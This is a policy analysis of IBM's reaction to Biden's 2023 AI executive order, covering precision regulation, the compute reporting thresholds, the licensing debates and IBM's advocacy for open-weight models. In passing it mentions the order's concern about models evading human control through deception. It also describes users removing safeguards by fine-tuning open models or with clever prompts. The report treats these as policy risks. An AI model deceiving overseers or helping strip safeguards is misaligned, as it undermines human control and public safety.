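# IBM's response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence

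## What the order required and what IBM already believed about regulation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies many tasks, including assessing whether AI could help people build weapons and speeding up visas for researchers. It also told the Commerce Department to require information from the companies building the largest models. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

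IBM is a technology company that sells AI mainly to other businesses, which use it for work such as running supply chains and detecting fraud. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, welcomed the order on the day Biden signed it. By 2023, IBM had been arguing for almost four years for what it called "precision regulation", the idea that the law should govern particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than regulate the technology itself. Parts of the order followed that idea closely, but the reporting duty for large models did not.

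### The provisions that mattered to IBM

Section 4.2 of the order set out the reporting duty, which covered any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to put it into effect.

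A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The order classified one as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values inside a model, also called weights) and performed well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria counted as dual-use even if the finished product had built-in safeguards.

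Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their training activities and plans, and the physical and digital security around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The order also set thresholds that a company could check against its own computing budget. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that sat in a single data centre, had very fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its peak without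 pause, would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10^26 threshold.

Section 4.2 required companies to inform the government, but they could then carry on without waiting for permission. A related clause directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring firms that rent out computing power, as IBM does, to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

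Section 4.1 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, to issue guidelines for safe AI development and deployment within 270 days, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". These included red-teaming procedures and a supplement on generative AI to NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework. NIST also had to help provide testbeds, which are controlled settings where developers can try out a system.

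Section 4.6 dealt with models whose weights anyone can download and run. The order set no policy on these models but gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the President. It cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", since anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

Section 10 covered the government's own use of AI. The White House budget office had 150 days to write guidance for agencies. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever its AI affected people's rights or safety: checking data quality, looking for discriminatory effects, telling people about the use of AI, monitoring the system in use, and offering human review of adverse decisions. The guidance would also recommend how to apply these practices to systems that agencies bought and how to have vendors' claims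 about their products independently checked. For a company that sells to the government, those recommendations could matter as much as a regulation. The order also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright.

Section 10 therefore imposed duties based on how an agency's use of AI affected people, regardless of the software involved. The duties in Section 4.2 depended instead on the model itself and began before anyone had used it.

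### Precision regulation

IBM had taken a side on that choice on 21 January 2020, the day before its then chief executive, Ginni Rometty, was due to lead a panel on AI in Davos. Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, described the aim as rules stricter than industry would write for itself but looser than governments might impose. Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president of government and regulatory affairs, gave IBM's reason: if companies just said no, or waited, governments would end up reacting to some event, and "then you will get more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation".

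Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who directed IBM's Policy Lab from Washington and Brussels, wrote the policy paper, *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. It has three pillars. Accountability should be proportionate to the application's risk and the company's role. Companies should be open about where and how they use AI and why it reaches its conclusions. They should also test for bias before release, and again during use where appropriate, to establish that a system is fair and secure.

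The point about roles rested on a distinction between "providers", which contribute research, tools and software interfaces, and "owners", which train, manage, operate or own the models that go into commercial use. A company can be both. Under this approach, responsibility should fall on whoever has more control over preventing a given harm. The distinction was slightly dated by 2023, when a few companies were training very large models that thousands of others put to use. In later statements, IBM refers instead to "developers" or "creators" and "deployers".

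Hagemann and Leclerc then made five demands on companies, each to apply more or less strictly according to risk:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, answerable for internal guidance and compliance.
2. Assess every system's potential for harm, looking at its intended use, its users, how far they rely on it and how much it does without human involvement. High-risk uses need a detailed assessment, which the company documents, keeps for a minimum period and makes available for audit.
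3. Disclose the purpose of an AI system to consumers and businesses. This does not extend to source code or trade secrets.
4. Be able to explain any determination with significant implications for an individual, and keep audit trails of the input and training data.
5. Test for bias, robustness and security before sale or deployment and afterwards.

They did not ask for a new law on the fifth demand. They argued that companies could do such testing well without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements" by following agreed definitions, best practices and global standards. They said governments should have bodies such as NIST bring interested parties together to write those standards, pay for testbeds, and reward companies that adopt the standards voluntarily. One possible reward was a liability safe harbour, which gives a company some protection from legal claims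 if it has certified that it follows recognised standards. Laws against discrimination would still apply to automated decisions as they did to human ones.

The NIST guidelines and testbeds in Biden's order closely match two of these requests, but the order offered no safe harbour. The weak point of the 2020 scheme is that each company does the first risk assessment of its own product. A firm that rates a risky system as harmless avoids most of the later requirements, and the paper proposes little to prevent this beyond the firm's own ethics official and the threat of existing law.

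IBM partly repaired this in 2023. By then ChatGPT had drawn attention to general-purpose models, and some people in Washington wanted rules for the models themselves. IBM's Christina Montgomery answered them on 16 May 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023) compared AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, and the rules for each depend mainly on the use and hardly at all on the wrench. Montgomery said that regulating AI apart from its application would be "a serious error" that would arbitrarily hold back innovation. She also rejected the six-month pause in AI development that some were calling for.

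Montgomery's proposals were firmer than those of 2020 in several respects. She wanted official guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, rather than leaving companies to decide alone. For those uses, she wanted the law to require impact assessments, in which a company shows how its system performs in tests for bias and how else it could affect the public, and attests that it has done the work. Companies would still conduct the assessments themselves, without an outside auditor. She also wanted the law to require developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. This duty would apply even before a model had a specific use, so IBM's objection to regulating the technology itself was not absolute.

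### A restaurant chatbot and a hiring system

Montgomery illustrated the doctrine with a chatbot that recommends restaurants and a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment. Suppose a company sells both, and an employer buys the second to rank job applicants. The table combines IBM's 2020 and 2023 proposals and compares them with the order's reporting duty.

| Rule | Restaurant chatbot | Hiring system |
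|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A brief appraisal would probably do | A detailed, documented assessment that auditors can inspect |
| Disclosure | Users should know that they are dealing with a machine | Applicants should know that AI plays a part in the decision |
| Explanation | Little or none, since a poor suggestion costs a dinner | The system must show how and why it ranked a person as it did |
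| Bias | Light testing in line with general standards | Testing before sale and during use, and an impact assessment required by law |
| Responsibility | Mostly the company that offers the chatbot | The vendor for the design and testing, the employer for monitoring and for obeying discrimination law |
| Section 4.2 of the order | A report only if the underlying model crosses the threshold | A report only if the underlying model crosses the threshold |

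The last row shows why IBM thought regulating the model itself was a poor approach. Both products might run on the same foundation model, and an official could not learn from a report on its training whether the employer was turning away older applicants. A small model would take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so no report would be required even if its results were badly discriminatory. Section 10 would address the problem much more directly, but only if the employer were a federal agency.

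The comparison also favours IBM, because in both cases somebody chooses a use and can answer for it. The dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use model are different. A person who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen has not deployed a product in a regulated field and would not file an impact assessment, so the rules for high-risk uses that cover the employer do not cover this person. Only the developer can test for the danger in advance, and section 4.2 required developers to report the results of such tests.

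### Liability in place of licences

In *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, an essay published under his name in Inquirer Business on 10 October 2023, Krishna urged policymakers to regulate the risks of AI rather than its algorithms, hold those who create and deploy it accountable, and support open innovation instead of a licensing regime. He wrote that an employer using AI in hiring could not claim immunity from a discrimination charge, and that a developer whose financial algorithm promoted fraud should be liable for the harm. In a longer version addressed to Congress and the administration, he opposed giving AI a legal shield like Section 230, which he called a "cautionary tale". That provision of a 1996 law protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post.

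Biden's order contains a similar principle, that using new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". The quotation is from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, titled *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

In Politico's interview *IBM CEO*, Krishna said that people take more care over what they create when they are legally liable for it, and admitted that this view probably did not make him popular with everyone in the industry. He accepted that IBM would be exposed too, but said its risk was smaller because it mainly builds models for other companies, which have their own financial reasons to obey the law, whereas all kinds of people use OpenAI's ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2. The rule he proposed would therefore have weighed more heavily on some of his competitors than on IBM, so his position was less of a sacrifice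 than it sounds, though that does not make it a bad rule.

It was also narrower than the headline suggested. Four months earlier, in written answers to senators, Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, had said that AI needed no new liability framework because existing common law could mostly work through the questions. She wanted federal rules to displace state laws on similar concerns, and she wanted expert agencies to enforce them instead of giving individuals a private right of action, or a right to sue under the new rules. A rejected job applicant could still bring a claim under discrimination law, but only an agency could act if the employer had merely skipped its impact assessment. On this reading, IBM's talk of liability is consistent with its earlier interest in safe harbours. Montgomery said at the May hearing that the company wanted liability to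 depend on "reasonable care", and a firm that had followed recognised standards would have good evidence that it had taken such care.

IBM differed from other large companies on licensing. At the same hearing, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a licence from a commission. He added that an agency that could take a licence away would give companies a strong incentive to behave, and Altman agreed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the third witness, wanted a cabinet-level organisation because he thought the risks were too many and the field too fast-moving for existing agencies working separately. He also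 wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed an authority that would audit certain systems for harms before granting a licence.

Unlike a lawsuit, a licence provides a check before any damage occurs. Liability works well when the harm is limited, the victim can show who caused it and the company can pay. When a hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant, those conditions hold reasonably often. A large biological attack might not meet any of them, and the prospect of a judgment years later might do little to restrain a company racing its rivals to release a model.

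In May, when Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce such tools, Montgomery replied "some of them potentially, yes", though she opposed a new agency. IBM's position had hardened by September. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports that at a closed Senate forum on the 13th, Krishna spoke against the licensing proposals that other companies favoured. *Top U.S. tech leaders at Senate meeting agree AI regulation is needed* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that he opposed them on the grounds that they would harm innovation.

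Krishna made the argument more fully in the October essay. He wrote that a licensing regime would raise costs, put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage and "cement the market power of a few players". He also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Lawyers, tests and months of waiting cost a start-up about as much as they cost a large company, which can spread the expense over far more revenue. Established firms also have the experts a new agency would consult when writing its criteria. Krishna cited the semiconductor industry as a precedent, where the government has never licensed the invention of a chip and instead regulates when, where and how people use it.

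Altman's threshold partly answers this objection, since a start-up with a modest model would need no licence. But it would not help a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders, or a group that wanted to release the weights of a powerful model publicly. Open models also pose a practical problem for licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* points out that AI algorithms, unlike broadcasting frequencies, are not scarce. Capable models are already free to download, and their developers keep improving them. Requiring a licence for the largest models would leave the free models in circulation.

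Much of the disagreement is about whether a very large model is more like a chip or more like a reactor. Krishna acknowledged the dangers that led others to compare it to a reactor. In an interview with the Sunday Times eight days before Biden signed the order, he called fears about national security "well founded" and named bioterrorism and attacks on infrastructure among the misuses worth worrying about (Armitage, 2023). He had a remedy for cases where a company's carelessness causes such harm, but he offered much less for finding out beforehand whether a model could cause it. Section 4.2 of Biden's order addressed that by requiring reports and red-team results, though it did not require a licence.

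## IBM's welcome of October 2023 and its reservations

IBM was represented at the White House when Biden signed the order, and Krishna published a statement of about 250 words the same day. He did not openly criticise anything in the order, but his reservations appear in one sentence beginning with "But" and in the provisions he chose to mention.

### The statement of 30 October

Krishna began *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* by calling the order's focus on how agencies use and buy AI "critical", because the government's "massive purchasing power can set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI". Suppliers that want federal contracts have to meet the government's conditions, and they may find it cheaper to build one product to that standard than to keep a laxer version for everyone else. Private buyers would then benefit even if no law covered them. Government purchasing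 has much less influence on companies that sell mainly to consumers.

Krishna was also pleased that the order created opportunities for research into the safety of foundation models. Section 4 covered most of that research and also imposed a duty to report on the same models, which Krishna did not mention.

Krishna then qualified his welcome, writing that "the best way to address potential AI safety concerns" was open innovation, IBM's phrase for developing AI through openly shared models, code and research. He expected a mix of creators, developers and academics to advance the science of safety quickly and to increase competition. He gave no evidence for this and did not name the alternative he thought was worse, but he had spoken against licensing at the Senate forum less than seven weeks earlier. The order had also just opened a consultation on models whose weights anyone can download,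 and his claim makes most sense as an early argument in that consultation.

IBM's own products were only partly open at the time. Its watsonx platform, which businesses use to build and manage AI, included open-source models through a partnership with the start-up Hugging Face, according to Axios' *IBM's generative AI strike force* (2023). But IBM's first Granite language model was proprietary.

Krishna ended by turning to Congress. He wrote that the order was "just the beginning" and that IBM wanted risk-based regulation with "firm guardrails" that would also keep the United States ahead in AI innovation and open-source development. IBM needed Congress for much of its programme. Montgomery had asked in June for a federal law overriding state rules, which an executive order could not provide, and a later president could quickly revoke an order.

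The statement does not mention the reporting duty, the computing thresholds or the Defense Production Act, a notable omission because section 4.2 contained the order's main direct demands on private companies. Krishna's emphasis on federal agencies was otherwise a fair reading of the order, which AGORA classes as applying primarily to the government.

Krishna's silence on the duty is weak evidence that he opposed it. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and he also left out things that IBM liked. He did not mention the NIST guidelines and testbeds that IBM had wanted since 2020, or liability, which he had argued for in print 20 days earlier.

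### The commitments IBM had already signed

Krishna's second comment on the order appeared in DBTA's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Create AI Regulations*. He said that IBM "proudly supports the White House voluntary commitments on AI" and that these commitments matched the company's long-standing practices.

IBM had made the commitments late. In May 2023 the White House invited the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss AI. Krishna did not attend, and told Axios that this gave him more time to court clients who cared about accuracy. Seven companies made the first round of commitments in July, and IBM joined the second round on 12 September, with Adobe, Cohere, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

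The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists what the companies promised. They agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers including biosecurity and cybersecurity risks. They would share information about managing risks, including attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do.

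Testing and the protection of weights were also two of the main subjects of the reports required by section 4.2, so IBM had accepted much of the substance of the duty seven weeks before Biden imposed it. The commitments went further by covering small models as well as large ones, because they had no computing threshold. They also included outside testing, which Montgomery had not asked Congress to require. But they were promises, and the White House announced no penalty for breaking them.

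In the commitments, the companies agreed that developers should release model weights only "when intended and when security risks are considered". This allows open models if the developer considers the dangers first. Krishna attached no such condition to open innovation in his October statement.

### How well the order fitted precision regulation

The rules for federal agencies closely followed IBM's proposals. Biden's order called for a chief AI officer at every agency, much as IBM had wanted every company to appoint a lead AI ethics official. Montgomery had also asked for official guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk. Section 10.1 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required the White House budget office to specify which government uses agencies should presume to affect people's rights or safety. An agency would probably have to follow the full set of minimum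 practices if it used AI to help decide benefit claims, but probably none of them if it used the same model to summarise meetings.

Biden was stricter than IBM had been in two ways. Agencies would have to report publicly on whether they were complying, and the recommended independent checks on vendors went beyond the self-assessment IBM had proposed. Krishna praised the purchasing rules without mentioning that they might lead to outside evaluation of IBM's own products.

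Section 4.3 took a similar approach to part of the private sector. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to build NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Senior White House officials would then coordinate steps to make appropriate parts of those guidelines mandatory. The same software could face stricter rules in a power station than in a shop, which is roughly what IBM meant by regulating how AI is used.

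The reporting duty was a poor fit because its interim threshold counted only training operations, regardless of how dangerous the model was. A computing threshold is practical, however, because developers know roughly how much computing they will use before they start training a model, but may learn what it can do only afterwards.

Krishna continued to argue against this kind of trigger in general terms. In Yahoo Finance's *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology* (May 2024), he compared regulating AI itself to regulating dial-up modems in 1995 out of concern about the internet. The comparison is a stronger argument against licensing than against section 4.2, because the internet would probably have developed much as it did if the government had only asked modem makers to report their plans and test results.

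### What the reporting duty would have cost IBM

IBM's models were far too small to trigger the duty. A rough calculation needs only a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model afterwards. This gives a standard approximation:

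training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

IBM Research's *Granite Foundation Models* describes Granite 13B, the company's main language model at the time, which had 13 billion parameters. IBM trained the first version on 1 trillion tokens and continued training to 2.5 trillion for the second. Training the second version therefore took an estimated 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^23, operations. The order's threshold was 10^26, about 500 times higher.

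The hardware figures provide a check on this estimate. IBM used 256 Nvidia A100 processors for a total of 2,208 hours, at 120 trillion operations per second. If that was the speed per processor, as is usually reported, the total was 256 × 2,208 × 3,600 × (1.2 × 10^14), or about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. That would make the threshold about 400 times higher. At the same pace, those 256 processors would have needed about a century to reach it.

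Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), an entry in an index that scores AI developers on transparency, repeats the number of tokens, processors and hours. However, it lists the computing used as 240 teraflops, which is the sum of the speeds of two training periods, not a total amount of computing. IBM's report gives no total either, so the figures here remain estimates.

Later Granite models came closer to the threshold but stayed well below it. According to Kili Technology's *Data Story*, IBM released Granite 4.2 on 25 August 2026 in sizes of up to 30 billion parameters and used about 15 trillion tokens for initial training. The table assumes that the largest version was trained on all of them.

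| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 13B, first version | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | about 1,300 times |
| Granite 13B, second version | 13 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | about 500 times |
| Granite 4.2, largest version | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | about 37 times |

IBM kept its models small for business reasons. TIME's *How IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Is Thinking About AI and Quantum Computing* places IBM among the companies betting on lean, cheap models tailored to particular tasks, unlike OpenAI, which builds massive ones. As long as IBM kept to that strategy, it would not have to report on its models to the government unless the Commerce Department sharply lowered the reporting threshold.

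A model of Granite's size could have met only the order's lower threshold, which applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Training the second version of Granite 13B took about twice the 10^23 operations set by that threshold, but the threshold did not apply because IBM had trained the model on text and code.

The computers that trained Granite were also too small to require reporting. Together they performed about 3 × 10^16 operations per second, less than 1/3,000 of the order's threshold for a computing cluster. The order counted a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, which is higher than its working speed, but by far less than a factor of 3,000.

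The order stood to affect IBM's cloud business more. Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of foreign customers. The resellers would have to keep customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. These checks would apply to anyone abroad who opened an account through a reseller, whether or not they trained an AI model. This paperwork would probably have cost IBM more than the reporting duty, and Krishna did not mention it in his statement either.

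### Krishna's interview in December

Krishna discussed the reporting duty in an interview with CNBC. Gairola (2023), in *IBM CEO Says All AI Regulations, Even President Biden's Latest Executive Order*, reported on 8 December that Krishna supported making AI companies disclose their safety tests to the government, though he called all regulation "imperfect". Storyboard18's *Having safeguards is better than having no guardrails* (2023) quotes him at more length, saying he had no concerns about telling the federal government which tests IBM had done and repeating his case for legal liability.

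He worried that officials might put the information in a public database and reveal a company's "secret recipes". He argued that companies should be able to keep their own ways of doing things as part of competition, but called this a concern "on the edges". The government had not yet explained how the reporting would work, and he hoped to persuade NIST, the Commerce Department or whoever else wrote the rules to allow for confidentiality. He had no real objection if they did.

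Section 4.2 did not require anyone to publish the companies' reports, but it did not guarantee confidentiality either, so the request was reasonable. It was also modest, since the rule conflicted with IBM's doctrine and Krishna could have argued that the trigger itself was wrong.

The danger was hypothetical for Granite, because IBM did not have to report on the model and had chosen to publish a good deal about it. IBM Research named all 20 sources of training data and described the filtering, the hardware and many of the training settings. Krishna's wish for secrecy is also slightly at odds with his October argument that openness is the best route to safety. The two are compatible if a company may decide for itself what to share, as IBM did with Granite.

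The duty Krishna accepted did not cover IBM's own models, so accepting it required little of the company. His acceptance shows that he did not regard reporting to the government as wrong in principle, but it is very little evidence of how IBM would have reacted to a rule that did cover its models.

### How other companies reacted

The day after the signing, the White House (2023) published a collection of favourable reactions, which does not quote IBM. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the order "another critical step forward" and said that AI could lower the government's costs and improve its services. Kent Walker of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that Alphabet was still reviewing the order but was confident that its existing practices would align with the order's principles. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called the order the "gold standard" for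 regulating AI at that moment and praised its "thoughtful but scoped oversight focused on practical risks".

None of the companies or business groups in the collection mentioned the duty to report on large models, so IBM's silence was not unusual. Silence meant something different for Microsoft and Alphabet, which were much more likely to train a model above the threshold. The White House chose these quotations because they were favourable, so we cannot use them to determine what reservations the companies had.

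Krishna was unusual in using his welcome to argue for open innovation. In the collection, even the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group for open-source software security, simply supported the order. Several others praised the parts of the order closest to their own business. Digimarc, which sells digital watermarking, was encouraged by the order's attention to watermarks, and a group of AI security companies welcomed its framework for emerging security threats.

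### Principle and commercial interest

Krishna's welcome can be read in the same way. In his October statement, he said IBM was "uniquely positioned to help government agencies" adopt AI responsibly, and in the comment DBTA published, he used almost the same words and named watsonx. The platform included what Axios called a "toolkit for governance", and agencies with new duties to monitor and document their AI would be obvious customers. Storyboard18 reports that watsonx had bookings in the low hundreds of millions of dollars in the third quarter of 2023, so IBM had a growing business to promote.

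The order also helped such suppliers by giving the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, 90 days to write a framework for prioritising generative AI products at FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use. It encouraged agencies to seek modernisation money for AI projects too. By April 2026, IBM's *Corporate news* had announced FedRAMP clearance for 11 AI and automation products, several of them from watsonx. Trump had rescinded the order more than a year earlier, so the announcement is evidence of IBM's interest in federal customers, not of a benefit from the order.

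The main reply to this objection is that Hagemann and Leclerc published IBM's doctrine of precision regulation in January 2020, more than three years before watsonx and nearly four years before the order. IBM therefore did not invent it to sell that product or to flatter Biden. The 2020 paper is better evidence of this than Montgomery's testimony to the Senate, which came only a week after news of the watsonx launch.

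But IBM's commercial interests were older still, since it had been selling AI to businesses for years by 2020. A doctrine that puts the heaviest duties on particular uses suits a company whose customers already have lawyers and compliance departments. Krishna's support for liability looks more costly, but IBM was already using a form of liability as a selling point. It accepted contractual responsibility for certain intellectual property claims against customers who used Granite on watsonx.

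The reporting duty offers a better test, because IBM's principles and its commercial interests favoured different responses. A strict believer in precision regulation would have objected to a rule based on computing power. IBM had little commercial reason to object, since the rule didn't cover its models but did cover rivals building larger ones. Krishna accepted the rule, which is some evidence for the commercial explanation, though weaker because Montgomery had already asked for disclosure by developers in May.

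Krishna opposed licensing, although a licence required only above a high threshold would also have spared Granite and burdened IBM's larger rivals. IBM had a commercial reason to resist licences as well as a principled one, because watsonx relied partly on open-source models built by others, and a licensing regime could have made the most capable of those harder to release.

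## How IBM argued for open models while the order was carried out

Five weeks after Krishna welcomed Biden's order, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote the open development of AI. The Commerce Department still had to hold the consultation the order required on open-weight models, which are models with downloadable weights. IBM argued for these models throughout 2024, both through the Alliance and in its own name.

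### The AI Alliance

The Alliance began on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. *AI Alliance launches* (Alsop, 2023) lists the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, Sony, Oracle, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and many universities. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were absent. The first four already had their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. By September 2024 the Alliance had 117 members, according to *Open Source AI* (Annunziata, 2024), a set of slides by IBM's director of AI open innovation.

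Much of the Alliance's planned work was technical. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* describes plans for shared benchmarks, a catalogue of vetted safety tools and support for open foundation models. The members also meant to inform public debate about "precision regulation for AI", IBM's own phrase since 2020. Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, wrote on launch day that the Alliance would argue for open innovation to policymakers and regulators. In *The future of AI is too important*, Gil (2023) warned that a few companies with closed models were close to gaining "consolidated control of AI".

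Joshua New of IBM's Policy Lab published the company's own recommendations the same day. In the passage Futurum Group quotes, New asked governments to reject licensing and regulate applications of AI "regardless of whether it is open or closed". He also wanted the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States to favour openly developed standards and give open access to safety research. This applied precision regulation to open models, since a law that deals only with uses need not distinguish between models whose weights are public and those whose weights are not. But publishing the weights changes who can use a model and whether anyone can stop them.

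*Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, as calling fears about open-source innovation "a classic regulatory capture approach". He said Microsoft had for decades opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a former IBM executive, quotes scholars who similarly thought companies promoting openness were using it as "a rhetorical wand" to strengthen their own positions. Both charges are plausible, but they don't help much in judging whether open models are dangerous.

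### IBM's submissions in 2024

NIST asked for advice on the tasks the order had given it, including the guidelines on safe development. Its list of comments includes one from IBM, received on 1 February 2024, but gives only names and dates.

IBM later commented on NIST's draft guidance on secure software development for generative AI. Livesay (2024) reported in *IBM to NIST* on 24 June that the company wanted "a clear delineation of the roles and responsibilities for developers and deployers". IBM had made much the same distinction between providers and owners in 2020. The distinction matters more for open models, because a developer that has published its weights can't control what others do to them. If the guidance left the roles vague, the original developer could be held responsible for a stranger's modifications, or nobody could be.

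The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation on open-weight models, which closed on 27 March 2024 with 332 comments. According to Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, IBM asked the government to preserve and prioritise the benefits of open innovation, which it named as greater safety, national competitiveness, wider access to the technology and transparency. The summary of IBM's comment is only one sentence long and mentions no danger that would lead IBM to accept limits on release, though the full comment may mention one.

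Other organizations' requests in the same collection dealt more directly with risk. Meta wanted common standards for risk assessments, and Intel wanted security protocols for finding and reporting vulnerabilities. The AI Alliance asked for independent research into the added risks of open models and for frameworks to manage them. IBM helped lead the Alliance, but the requests in the Alliance's comment were not necessarily all IBM's own.

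The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, urged the government in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

### The safety argument for openness

IBM's fullest explanation during the consultation period came from Alessandro Curioni, the director of IBM Research Europe. Curioni (2024) wrote it for the World Economic Forum, as *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone of technology*. Together with what Gil and New had written, it gives an argument in four steps:

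1. An open model is available for experts around the world to examine, as well as for the developer's own staff.
2. More examiners find more flaws, including some the developer would have missed.
3. Researchers who have access to the model and its data can correct those flaws faster.
4. Companies that cannot afford to train a large model can build on an open one, so control of AI does not pass to a few firms.

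Curioni added two qualifications. He was not claiming "that all AI should be open", and he thought open and proprietary models both needed governance.

NTIA's findings support the first and fourth steps fairly well. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, the agency wrote that open weights let universities, non-profits and individuals take part in safety research by looking for vulnerabilities, studying how watermarks fail and investigating how models work internally. Open models also brought in developers with fewer resources and spread control of the market. Hospitals and banks could run a model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, which would appeal to many of IBM's customers.

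The third step is the weakest, because it relies on a comparison with open-source software such as the Linux operating system, which IBM had backed since the 1990s. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, programmers write a fix and users install it to protect themselves. But nobody can read billions of model weights the way a programmer reads code, so finding a flaw in a model usually takes experiments, and fixing it usually takes more training.

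The correction also differs in whom it protects. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a weapon protects other people from the user, so someone who wants that help has no reason to install the safer version. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a related point in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), arguing that open-weight models bring only some of the benefits of open-source software.

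### What happens after release

NTIA described difficulties that are greater with open models than with closed ones. Users can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) and then pass the altered model on. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch.

People can also get around the safeguards of closed models, often with clever prompts. But the developer of a closed model can screen users' prompts and, if it lets users fine-tune the model, add safety examples to their training data. NTIA found that these defences do not work reliably once the weights are public. Developers also can no longer see how people use the model, since anyone can run it privately, including both hospitals that want the privacy and criminals.

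The second difficulty is that nobody can recall published weights. NTIA gave the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Even if a website such as Hugging Face removes a model, people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing copies.

A developer can therefore reverse a mistaken decision to withhold a model, but not a mistaken decision to publish one. That is a good reason for caution with the most capable models, but a weaker reason to restrict models like IBM's, which were much smaller and for which delay would also have had drawbacks.

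### Marginal risk

NTIA did not go straight from these difficulties to a case for restrictions. It first asked how much danger open weights would add to the dangers people already faced, which it called their "marginal risk". A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

- It is greater when a dual-use model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
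- Future open models would add to the risk from those already released.

Suppose a company plans to publish a model that can explain how to make a toxin. The risk fails the first condition if people can get the same explanation as easily from a closed chatbot, and the second if a search engine finds equally useful instructions. It fails the third if people can already download a model that explains it just as well, because blocking the new model would achieve little.

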